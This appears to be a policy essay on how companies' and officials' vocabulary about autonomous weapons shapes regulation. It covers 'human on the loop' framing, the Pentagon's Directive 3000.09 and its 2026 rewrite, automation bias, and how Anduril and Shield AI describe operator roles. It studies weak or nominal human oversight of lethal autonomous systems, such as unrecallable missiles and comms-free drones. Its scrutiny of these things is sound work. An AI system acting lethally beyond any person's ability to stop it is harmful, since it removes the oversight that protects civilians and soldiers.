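# How AI Developers' Language About Autonomy and Oversight Shapes Regulation

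## How company language could change what counts as oversight

Laws and military policies on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly require people to oversee these systems. They seldom specify what the overseer must see, know or be able to stop, so officials decide that as they write guidance, sign contracts and approve products. Companies influence these decisions, partly through the words they choose for their own systems. Defense startups sell weapons with a "human on the loop" or with "supervised autonomy". Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, promise "responsible AI". Phrases like these plausibly affect what lawmakers accept as adequate oversight, but the effect is hard to check because governments use many of the same words.

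One aircraft can have several of these labels at once. In October 2025 the American defense company Anduril first flew the YFQ-44A, a prototype drone that the US Air Force may send into battle beside its piloted fighters. Jason Levin, a senior engineering executive at Anduril, wrote that the tests would inform how the Air Force would "integrate, fight with, and sustain truly autonomous aircraft", according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril drone wingman prototype makes first flight, Air Force says* (2025). Janes, a defense publisher, quoted Levin describing the tests as "semi-autonomous", with an "operator 'on the loop' but not in it". Both descriptions are fair, since the operator launched the aircraft by pressing a button, then watched as it flew its path and landed by itself. But Levin was describing flight, so neither label settles who would decide to fire a missile, which is what most people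 want to know about a combat drone.

### What framing is

Communication researchers call this kind of word choice framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". Salience means how easily an audience notices, understands and remembers a piece of information. Speakers can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment or recommend a remedy, and often several of these at once. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, in which journalists treated certain civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and US support for the other side as the remedy.

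"Human on the loop" fits this scheme fairly well. People who use the phrase treat an unwatched machine as the danger and a human watcher as the remedy, and they offer the reassurance that someone remains answerable. They leave out how many machines the watcher has to follow, what the screen shows, and how many seconds there are to respond. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a text includes.

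His main evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who saw this wording, 72 percent chose A. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same outcomes in terms of deaths, so that the certain option became "400 people will die", only 22 percent chose it.

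That does not show that a company can shape how a regulator sees an issue. The subjects had no advisers and nothing at stake, whereas a Senate staffer may hear from contractors, generals and campaigners in the same week. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody, since audiences bring their own stored ideas to what they read. Claes de Vreese's *News framing* separates frame-building, the process by which a frame emerges, from frame-setting, the interplay between the frame and what the audience already thinks. A claim that companies shape regulation needs evidence of both processes.

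A frame may be harder to shake off when it is built into a term rather than an argument. Entman, citing the sociologist William Gamson on "affirmative action", notes that once such a phrase is widely accepted, a speaker who avoids it risks losing credibility or not being understood. An official who avoids terms like "human in the loop" in a meeting where everyone else uses them is in much the same position.

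Framing overlaps with lobbying, lying and technical description, but the differences matter for evidence. Lobbyists want a particular decision from officials, and they can pursue it through meetings, money or draft text, with or without a frame. Unlike a lie, a frame can consist entirely of true statements. Allen Control Systems markets its Bullfrog robotic gun as an anti-drone weapon, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026). "Anti-drone" is accurate but omits the gun's ability to target people, which a lawmaker would probably ask about first. A technical description has enough detail for somebody to check it. Levin gave one when he explained that the YFQ-44A manages its flight controls and throttle without human command. Nobody can check "on the loop" in that way until he adds what the operator could have done to the aircraft, and how fast.

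Campaigners also frame the debate through their choice of words. A writer at Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, credited Human Rights Watch with sharpening the "killer robot" frame, which is no more neutral than "supervised autonomy".

If company phrases do change legal standards, they will most likely do so where the law is vague. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) objects that the EU AI Act and the main ethics guidelines call for effective human oversight without defining it as a distinct capacity that people can develop. An official applying such a rule has to decide what compliance looks like. If vendors already describe their products as having a human on the loop, the official may adopt that description and come to treat the presence of a supervisor as what the rule requires, even if no company has lied or lobbied.

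### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is a decision process in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by the person's place in that process. One of its examples, the SGR-1 sentry gun, can illustrate every position. South Korea installed the gun for testing in 2010 along the demilitarized zone between it and North Korea. The gun is stationary, and its heat and motion sensors can detect a person two miles away by day.

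With a human in the loop, the SGR-1 gun sends a warning to a command center, where soldiers can speak to the intruder and decide whether to shoot. The gun cannot fire without their order. South Korea was using it this way when Human Rights Watch wrote about it. With a human on the loop, the gun would open fire by itself while a soldier watched and could stop it. With the human out of the loop, it would fire and nobody could step in. Human Rights Watch also quoted an engineering journal's report that the SGR-1 has an "automatic mode, in which it can make the decision". In that mode, a soldier is on the loop if they are watching and can stop the gun, and out of the loop otherwise. Because the hardware is the same in all three cases, the label describes how the weapon is used and can change with a setting.

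The practical difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop is what happens when that person does nothing. If a soldier overseeing a gun is distracted, the gun still fires when the soldier is on the loop, but not when the soldier is in it.

Weapons with nobody in either position have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. Their Ukrainian maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

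Legislators encounter the terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" in official briefings as well as in sales material. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), written for Congress, matches these terms to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

In *The End of the Loop*, Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the whole vocabulary of the loop is no longer useful. His first objection is that nobody can say where the loop starts and ends. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car's distance from the traffic ahead, is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. The same difficulty arises with the fighter pilot in Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), who identifies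 a hostile aircraft and releases a missile, which then takes over.

This problem is acute in the program behind the YFQ-44A. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, said in 2022 that the pilot of the crewed aircraft would be "calling plays" for the drones around it. DiNapoli doubts that calling a play puts the pilot in the loop for the shot that follows, and notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. A Swedish test in January 2026 is also hard to classify. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the AI on a small drone chose its own target, but within a map that people had drawn. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) adds that someone pressed a button to start the exercise and that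 a pilot stood by with a continuous link but never used it. By the usual definition, that pilot was on the loop, although the article's headline reads "without human intervention".

DiNapoli also objects that the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" set no minimum for what the person does. An operator who pays no attention is still formally in the loop. His example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, and which has been described in all three ways. According to an Army publication, an operator certifies each target, which would put the operator in the loop. The military analyst Peter Singer describes an operator with only a veto and half a second to use it, which is on the loop at best. Others say the operator is effectively out of the loop.

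DiNapoli also thinks that talk of loops draws attention to whoever was at the controls and away from the people who designed and tested the machine. When the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy first blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli's last objection is that the metaphor puts the machine at the center and fits people around it. He would replace it with a form of meaningful human control, a standard many states want in a treaty on autonomous weapons. In his version, a person must be able to understand and shape what the system does.

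The complaints about the loop's unclear edges and missing minimum seem right, and they are the ones that matter for regulation, because a rule that requires a "human on the loop" leaves both undefined. The lesson of the *McCain* is a good one but has less to do with the term, since investigators blamed operators long before anyone talked about AI. The terms do mark one real distinction, between a machine that needs a person's permission to act and one that a person can veto. Xie and Cullen call the loop models useful in regulated professional settings but incomplete as an account of oversight. Their verdict is milder than DiNapoli's and probably fairer.

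### Automation bias

Supervisors who have a stop button and the time to press it may still not press it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when there is evidence that the machine is wrong. Singer observed that few C-RAM operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. The Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* warns that automation could become just complex enough for people to stop trying to understand it and "default to unearned trust". Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), argue that people cannot supervise largely autonomous machines for long stretches without rising risk, because they tune out. Their counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an alarm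 of a nuclear attack to be false. Petrov knew the limits of the warning system and had 30 minutes to decide, but a person supervising software that acts in milliseconds does not have that long. Automation bias can also affect people in the loop, because approval can turn into habit. A company may therefore describe its human role truthfully even though the oversight is close to nominal.

### Five questions about any system

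Officials can get past the label by asking five things about the people who are supposed to be in charge:

- Who oversees? A trained soldier with the authority to refuse is a different overseer from a vendor's technician or a customer.
- When? People can set limits beforehand, approve each action, watch while the system runs, or review what it did.
- What can they see? It may be the raw sensor picture, or only the machine's conclusion.
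- How long do they have?
- What can they stop? They may be able to cancel one action, shut the whole system down, or do nothing at all after launch.

Expert groups have asked for much of this in definitions of human control of weapons, several of which DiNapoli collects. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted a commander to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked for informed operators, sufficient information, testing and training, but did not require a means to abort. DiNapoli agrees with the think tank on this point. He considers a duty to allow intervention too narrow and out of step with what states already do, since at least 30 of them use autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive systems. Experts therefore disagree about whether to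 require the power to stop an attack, but a regulator can ask what a person could do to stop one without requiring that power. If the answer is "nothing, once it has fired," the regulator can then decide whether to accept it.

Two air-defense weapons, C-RAM and Anduril's Roadrunner, show how much oversight can vary under one label. Anduril calls Roadrunner, a jet-powered interceptor, an "operator-supervised Autonomous Air Vehicle", according to SOFX's *Anduril Begins Mass Production of Roadrunner Interceptor Drone* (2025). In both cases a person watches and can step in, so both weapons can be described as having a human on the loop.

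According to Singer, the C-RAM operator has half a second to intervene, and no one can recall the rounds after the gun fires. An Anduril executive told Defense Daily that Roadrunner's operator can follow the sensor feed after launch and bring some or all of the interceptors back to base if the threat turns out to be smaller than it looked. That gives the operator a later and more useful chance to stop. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Anduril Debuts Twin-Jet Autonomous Aircraft for Combatting Aerial Threats* also says Roadrunner gives operators more room to decide. It adds that one operator can launch and supervise several squadrons. Anduril presents this ratio as a selling point, but a person watching several squadrons cannot study every feed. These are the company's own descriptions and include no timings, so an official would need to ask how many seconds the operator has per interceptor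 during a large attack.

### How to tell influence from coincidence

A company's phrase may turn up in a law for reasons that have nothing to do with the company, so a claim of influence has to pass four checks. The company must have used the wording first. The policy text must match it, and a shared definition should count for much more than a shared buzzword. There must be a known channel through which the wording could have reached policymakers, such as a hearing, a consultation response or a contract negotiation. Finally, other explanations for the match must be ruled out.

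Companies may have popularized phrases such as "human on the loop", or given them a new meaning, but they did not introduce them to the Pentagon. *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* used "on the loop" in 2009, eight years before Anduril was founded. Human Rights Watch quoted its forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The plan also sets out a path toward full autonomy. "Supervised autonomy" was the stated goal of a US roadmap for ground robots that Human Rights Watch quoted in 2012, and DiNapoli found "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA.

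The fact that governments coined the term first is therefore a serious rival explanation, and sometimes a phrase reaches lawmakers directly from government, with no company involved. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the defense of North American airspace, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the military had to get away from "human in the loop" and adopt "human on the loop" to act "at the speed of relevance".

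Company and regulatory texts may also match because companies copied the regulator. "Operator-supervised" is very close to the Pentagon directive's category of human-supervised weapons, and a vendor that wants approval has good reason to use the approver's words.

Money or military need may have driven the outcome, regardless of the terms anyone used. Incoming mortar rounds leave little time for approval, and a drone that needs no data link is very hard to jam, according to InternetUA's account of the Swedish test. Such pressures push officials toward looser supervision even if companies say nothing, and the approved phrase may be only a convenient name for a decision officials had already made.

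Both sides may instead have taken the word from the same experts. Leins and Kaspersen trace "in the loop" to engineering, where it meant a person who could halt the system. They accuse policymakers, not companies, of adopting "on the loop" to move people further away. Engineers work for both ministries and contractors and bring their vocabulary with them.

The four checks are strict and will miss some real influence. For example, a committee might never ask how many seconds an operator has to intervene, because the phrase "human on the loop" made the matter sound settled. The law would then lack a clause on response time, and there would be no matching text to find. Evidence of this influence has to come from other sources, such as rival wording that lawmakers had before them and dropped, or experiments on how people judge the same system under different labels.

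Eight episodes offer enough material to apply the checks, because each has a company phrase on record, a policy text to compare it with, and a known or pending outcome. Four concern American defense: the Pentagon's directive, the sales vocabulary of defense startups, the contract terms that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon, and the bills in which Congress has tried to define human judgment over weapons. The others are the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the human oversight rule in the EU AI Act, the labs' safety frameworks that became legal duties, and the move from approving each step of an AI agent's work to monitoring it. This selection favors subjects on which companies talked a great deal and governments then acted, and leaves out those where nothing followed. The cases can therefore show whether and how influence occurred in a given instance, but not how often it occurs.

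## The Pentagon directive and the "human in the loop" rule it does not contain

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. Neither version uses the phrase "human in the loop" or requires a human to approve a shot before a weapon can kill. Many people who work on military AI believe the policy does require that approval, and some senior officers have said so in public. The belief seems to have spread mainly through officials, and less through companies than one might expect.

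### How the directive sorts weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the most recent public text, classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This class includes operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can stop an attack but do not have to approve it first. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may track them, control when to fire and steer itself in the final approach.

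The fit with the vocabulary of loops is only rough. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), "human in the loop" comes closest to the semi-autonomous class and "human on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. The class also decides, for the most part, whether a weapon needs two extra rounds of approval from senior officials:

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Nearest loop term | Two senior reviews? |
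|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as missiles | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | On the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised, in other lethal uses | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | On the loop | Yes |
| Autonomous and lethal, without supervision | The weapon | Out of the loop | Yes |

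The semi-autonomous label guarantees little human control after launch. Nobody can recall a "fire and forget" missile, but it qualifies as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on. Its operator may therefore have less control during the attack than the supervisor of an autonomous gun.

Designers must build all these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The rule governs design, so a weapon can satisfy it without a person judging each target. The department does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said at the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the surroundings.

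The directive answers the five oversight questions more firmly than the word "appropriate" suggests, though it leaves gaps. It names commanders and trained operators as the overseers, and the armed services must certify the training. Operators must get "transparent feedback on system status", which means they should know what the machine is doing but need not see the target. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input. The directive sets no minimum time for a person to react. All weapons need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but only the operator-supervised kind must, by definition, let somebody end an attack under way.

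### The two reviews and their exemptions

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs three signatures before formal development and three more before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The under secretary for research also signs before development, and the under secretary for acquisition also signs before fielding. They must check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing is adequate, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Breaking Defense pointed out that the reviews begin only when a program leaves the science and technology stage.

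Accounts differ on how hard the review is to pass. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the process "incredibly rigorous" in 2022. As evidence, he noted in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that no part of the department had tried to go through it. Michael Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes the reviews as a simple checklist of things any weapon should be able to show. His Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version, so he has some stake in its looking reasonable. The two accounts are compatible, since the questions may be ordinary even though requiring three such signatures is unusual. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according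 to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

Besides the weapons in the table, the department exempts autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones at all. It also does not cover systems that are not weapons, which matters for software that recommends targets.

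The 2023 rewrite made some substantive changes, but it changed less than its critics wanted. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) has "human operator" where the newer text has only "operator", though the newer glossary still defines an operator as a person. Officials widened the exemption for defensive weapons, which in 2012 covered the defense of crewed bases and vehicles, to include the defense of drones and uncrewed vessels. They also dropped a clause requiring that semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms be unable to pick new targets after losing communications. A weapon that did so would now count as autonomous and need the reviews. Officials tightened the text by defining a "specific target group" for the first time and excluding general classes, so an operator cannot "select" every tank of a certain model and call the weapon semi-autonomous. Human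 Rights Watch (2023) judged the result "an inadequate response" to the dangers.

Some of these edits are useful for tracing influence. In 2022, Allen asked for a diagram showing which weapons need senior review and for a rule on what happens when engineers retrain a weapon's AI. The 2023 text has a flow chart and a clause that sends a weapon back for review if its algorithms change substantially. Allen's requests came first and match these changes, and as a CSIS analyst writing about a policy under revision, he had an obvious way to influence it. But anyone rewriting a policy that colonels misread might have thought of a flow chart. The 2023 text also changed "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised". Anduril unveiled its "operator-supervised" Roadrunner interceptor eleven months later, in December 2023, so the company seems to have followed the regulator on this phrase.

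### Where Horowitz finds the human judgment

Horowitz wrote his 2025 article to correct three beliefs about the directive: that it bans some or all autonomous weapons, that it requires a human in the loop, and that it restricts research and prototyping. He thinks the second may do the most harm. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, he writes, and "This omission was intentional." The policy requires an informed human decision before the use of force, with someone accountable for it, but that decision can come well before the weapon finds a target.

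His main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can follow, the operator turns on an automatic mode and the gun engages them by itself. Navy ships have relied on it in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Horowitz says people exercise judgment when the commander authorizes the gun's use to protect the ship and again when the operator switches the mode. The directive doesn't require senior review of the Phalanx because the weapon is purely defensive.

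This is persuasive up to a point. The operator makes one decision that covers many targets, but the targets are missiles, the area is small and the need is clear. Even so, most people imagine something very different when they hear that a human is in the loop.

Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile with AI targeting, fired where enemy jamming has cut communications. A commander has authorized force and a pilot launches the missile. It switches on its seeker, uses a computer vision algorithm to look for a target, and destroys what it identifies. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz compares it with the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and says the difference is the smarter seeker.

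That understates the change. A pilot who fires at a chosen aircraft has judged that aircraft, but a pilot whose missile chooses among whatever it meets has judged only that aircraft of some kind, in some area, are fair to attack. The department separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons on this basis, so such a missile would probably need both senior reviews. The missile also raises a problem that Horowitz does not discuss. The department's AI principles, which the directive applies to weapons, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behavior. It is hard to see how a missile that cannot be recalled meets that requirement, unless the duty ends at launch.

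Horowitz says his other cases are harder still. The YFQ-44A and the other drones in its program are supposed to leave the use of force under a pilot's supervision. He imagines a second generation that may launch missiles at enemy bombers once it identifies them, with the commander who sent it held accountable. An autonomous tank would need much more oversight because ground combat is more varied. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use such weapons without weakening human accountability. But although a clean battlefield makes a machine's mistakes rarer, a commander who is formally accountable may still have had no way to foresee a particular mistake.

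Like DiNapoli, Horowitz would drop the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. But Horowitz prefers the term human judgment and defends the US government's long opposition to "meaningful human control", the standard DiNapoli adapts.

### Who spread the phrase

Officers are the best-documented source of the belief that this rule exists. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who set requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy gave the military no authority to take the human out of the loop. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, described a similar limit on lethal force against people, which he thought was "well within our current policies". Allen, who collected both remarks for CSIS, called Pelini "simply wrong". Allen is right about the authority, but Pelini also said that a person must come in "at some point" to authorize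 the engagement, which is close to Horowitz's own account.

Reporters helped spread the belief that the directive requires a human in the loop. Breaking Defense, covering Murray's remarks, described the requirement for a human in the decision as official Defense Department policy. Its January 2023 report on the reissued directive corrected this, quoting the explanation that the policy sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

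In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that, according to the Pentagon's directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous systems (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The official also said that the military keeps a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions".

The official's statement is wrong about the operator. The department defines the operator as the person who operates the weapon, and an autonomous weapon by definition needs nothing more from that person once activated. The word "always" is also wrong, because the Phalanx has been able to engage targets without operator action since 1980. The statement would be true of what Horowitz calls the operational loop, as distinct from the tactical one, because somebody always approves the mission and sends the force.

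Campaigners did spread the vocabulary. In 2012, Human Rights Watch classified robots by their relation to the loop. But campaigners do not seem to have spread the myth that the directive requires a human in the loop, since they complained that it permitted too much. Horowitz recalls advocacy groups that seemed to think the Pentagon was keeping killer robots in the basement, while many people inside the Pentagon thought such weapons were banned. A senior Air Force official did once use the campaign phrase "meaningful human control", despite the government's objections to it.

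Neither Allen nor Horowitz traces the phrase to a contractor. Just Security criticizes contractors for describing their products in whatever terms win contracts, but its example is Anduril's drone with an "operator on the loop", which claims less human control than the supposed rule would require. Firms that sell autonomy also had more to lose than to gain from a belief that the Pentagon could not buy it. This case therefore fails the first check for company influence. Nuclear policy is another likely source. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear weapons, and officials may have applied that promise to weapons it never covered.

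### What the mistake costs

Horowitz argues that the myth slows the military down because people do not propose weapons they believe are prohibited. Pelini is the best evidence for this. His job was to decide what counter-drone weapons the military needed, and he thought policy ruled out a kind of autonomy that Allen says the directive expressly exempts from senior review. But neither Allen nor Horowitz names a program that anyone abandoned because of the myth. If no one had applied for review by 2022, the reason could also be that the review was difficult or the technology immature.

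Whatever the effect was then, it is unlikely to be large now. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025 to buy and integrate drones, began with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion. Both figures come from CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande.

The opposite complaint is that the phrase reassures the public about a safeguard that does not exist. When NOTUS asked about AI in war, President Trump had just ordered a rewrite of the directive. A voter who heard that an operator is always in the loop would reasonably conclude that the law had no gap for Congress to fill. The reassurance is weak even where people do approve strikes. Critics warned at a September 2026 hearing in Washington that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting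 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A congressional watchdog also found in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons projects, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

Lawmakers who follow the subject do not seem to have become complacent. The Senate's defense bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for planning attacks, and its sponsors would have little reason to do that if they thought a stricter rule already applied. If the phrase "human in the loop" misleads anyone, it is more likely the general public, or members of Congress who never read the directive.

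Both complaints imply that people should stop saying "human in the loop" about a policy that does not require it. But Horowitz regards the existing policy as strong and wants officials to explain it better, while critics such as Human Rights Watch would want the missing safeguard put in writing. Even Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

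### The 2026 rewrite

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Previously, the Pentagon had to review its directives only once a decade. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The policy also bars any company from being able to switch off an AI system that troops depend on, though this matters more for contracts than for the directive.

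Neither "human in the loop" nor "human judgment" appears in the memorandum. "Human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors care little for it. The White House requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That is close to having a human on the loop. If a weapon cannot be recalled, corrective action might mean only fixing the next one. If the Pentagon copied this definition into the directive as its test of oversight, the standard would move from judgment before an attack toward monitoring during or after it. The memorandum does not order that change, and it leaves commanders responsible.

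A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) worried that a fast rewrite might shorten testing or curtail the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Much of his argument is military. If an autonomous weapon killed allied soldiers or local civilians, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in that country, and an adversary who knew this might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an accident. He asked six questions, about friendly fire, civilian harm and whether allies had received briefings, and requested answers by June 26. He did not ask whether a person must approve each strike, and sought instead to protect the directive's own standard. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him later in June.

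Two proposals published that summer would change what the directive covers. A Just Security article recommends keeping the definitions but tightening them for borderline cases. If a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them individually, or who is responsible if they hit something else. The article also raises the question of how broad a target group can be, but the 2023 text already excludes general classes, so the scattered formation is the better objection.

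The Just Security article also recommends that the Pentagon work out where AI agents that plan and carry out actions in several steps belong in its categories. Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military, promotes the use of such agents as "agentic warfare". If the revised directive adopted the word "agentic", the company's use of it would at least have come before the government text, which was not the case with "operator-supervised".

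Bondar and Mande would go further, arguing that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. They would therefore have the directive count any agent that can select and engage targets without an operator as an autonomous weapon, whether it sits inside a munition or is "the software that commands one". The war with Iran gives their proposal some support. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) note in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude there through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. Whether or not AI was involved, the error was in the information behind the strike, and rules about the munition would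 not have caught it.

The CSIS definition would not, however, cover software that proposes a target and waits for a person to click "approve", no matter how quickly the person clicks, because that software does not engage without an operator. The definition would cover it only if the military removed the approval step. Bondar and Mande also want the United States to move faster on autonomy, so they offer the wider rule as part of a plan for more such weapons, not as a way to limit them.

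The 90 days ran out on September 3, 2026. As of early December no revised directive appears to be public, so outsiders can read only the January 2023 version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may be withholding the update. The White House also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues in the same 90 days, so part of the new guidance may never be published. Meanwhile the department is building the organization that would use these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as its start date, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and at scale, and the wording Vincent quotes does not mention human judgment.

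## Defense startups: "on the loop" and "supervised autonomy"

The Pentagon does not say how much human judgment is "appropriate" for a given weapon, so officials depend partly on what sellers tell them about the operator's role. Executives at Anduril, Shield AI and the German company Helsing often talk about that role, and their accounts vary with the audience. Palantir, the data-analysis company, mostly sells software that helps officers find and approve targets, and is relevant here mainly because its executives have campaigned to change Pentagon procurement.

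### What the companies tell different audiences

Shield AI makes Hivemind, software that flies aircraft without a remote pilot. Its president is Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL. Tseng (2023) quoted the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a written statement to senators, *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security*, and said that Shield AI builds to it. In September 2024 he told TechCrunch that American weapons would never be fully autonomous. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide* quotes him as saying, "Congress doesn't want that." By 2026, in Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, he was telling a business audience that the use of lethal force is "100% a human decision" and that this was Pentagon and NATO policy as well as his company's.

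That is true of the Pentagon only if the decision can come well before the shot. Tseng seems to mean it that way, since he added that the system then helps carry out the "commander's intent". He gave military readers the reason in *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft* (Tseng, 2026), where he said Ukraine had forced the company to design for "zero dependency on connectivity". He expected China to cut communications in a war over Taiwan, causing any weapon that needs a live video or control link to its operator to fail. Military readers would understand that there may be no contact after launch, but someone who heard only the business interview would probably picture a person approving each strike.

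Anduril's executives are harder to sort by audience. Co-founder Palmer Luckey told television viewers in May 2025 that all the company's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets an operator intervene, according to CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*. In the same interview he praised the Dive XL, an unmanned submarine that could spend months on a mission "without communicating with it". A kill switch works only if an operator can communicate with the machine. The lack of contact may do no harm in the submarine's case, since Luckey described it as listening, hiding and following, but it weakens his claim about every weapon. On Fox News Sunday he argued that life-and-death decisions are too critical "to not apply the best technology available", according to Thubron's *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide*.

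Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, sounded more cautious in front of investors. In *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025), an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said, "Nobody is talking about having full-blown AI deciding who lives and dies." For an attack on an airfield, he imagined drones that find threats and "pop up to the human to ask to engage or not". For defense against drones, he wanted software that suggests a response and then carries it out automatically. He also said he did not want to design anything that "precludes more advanced forms of this over time". An investor could reasonably conclude that Anduril can change the approval step once customers trust the software.

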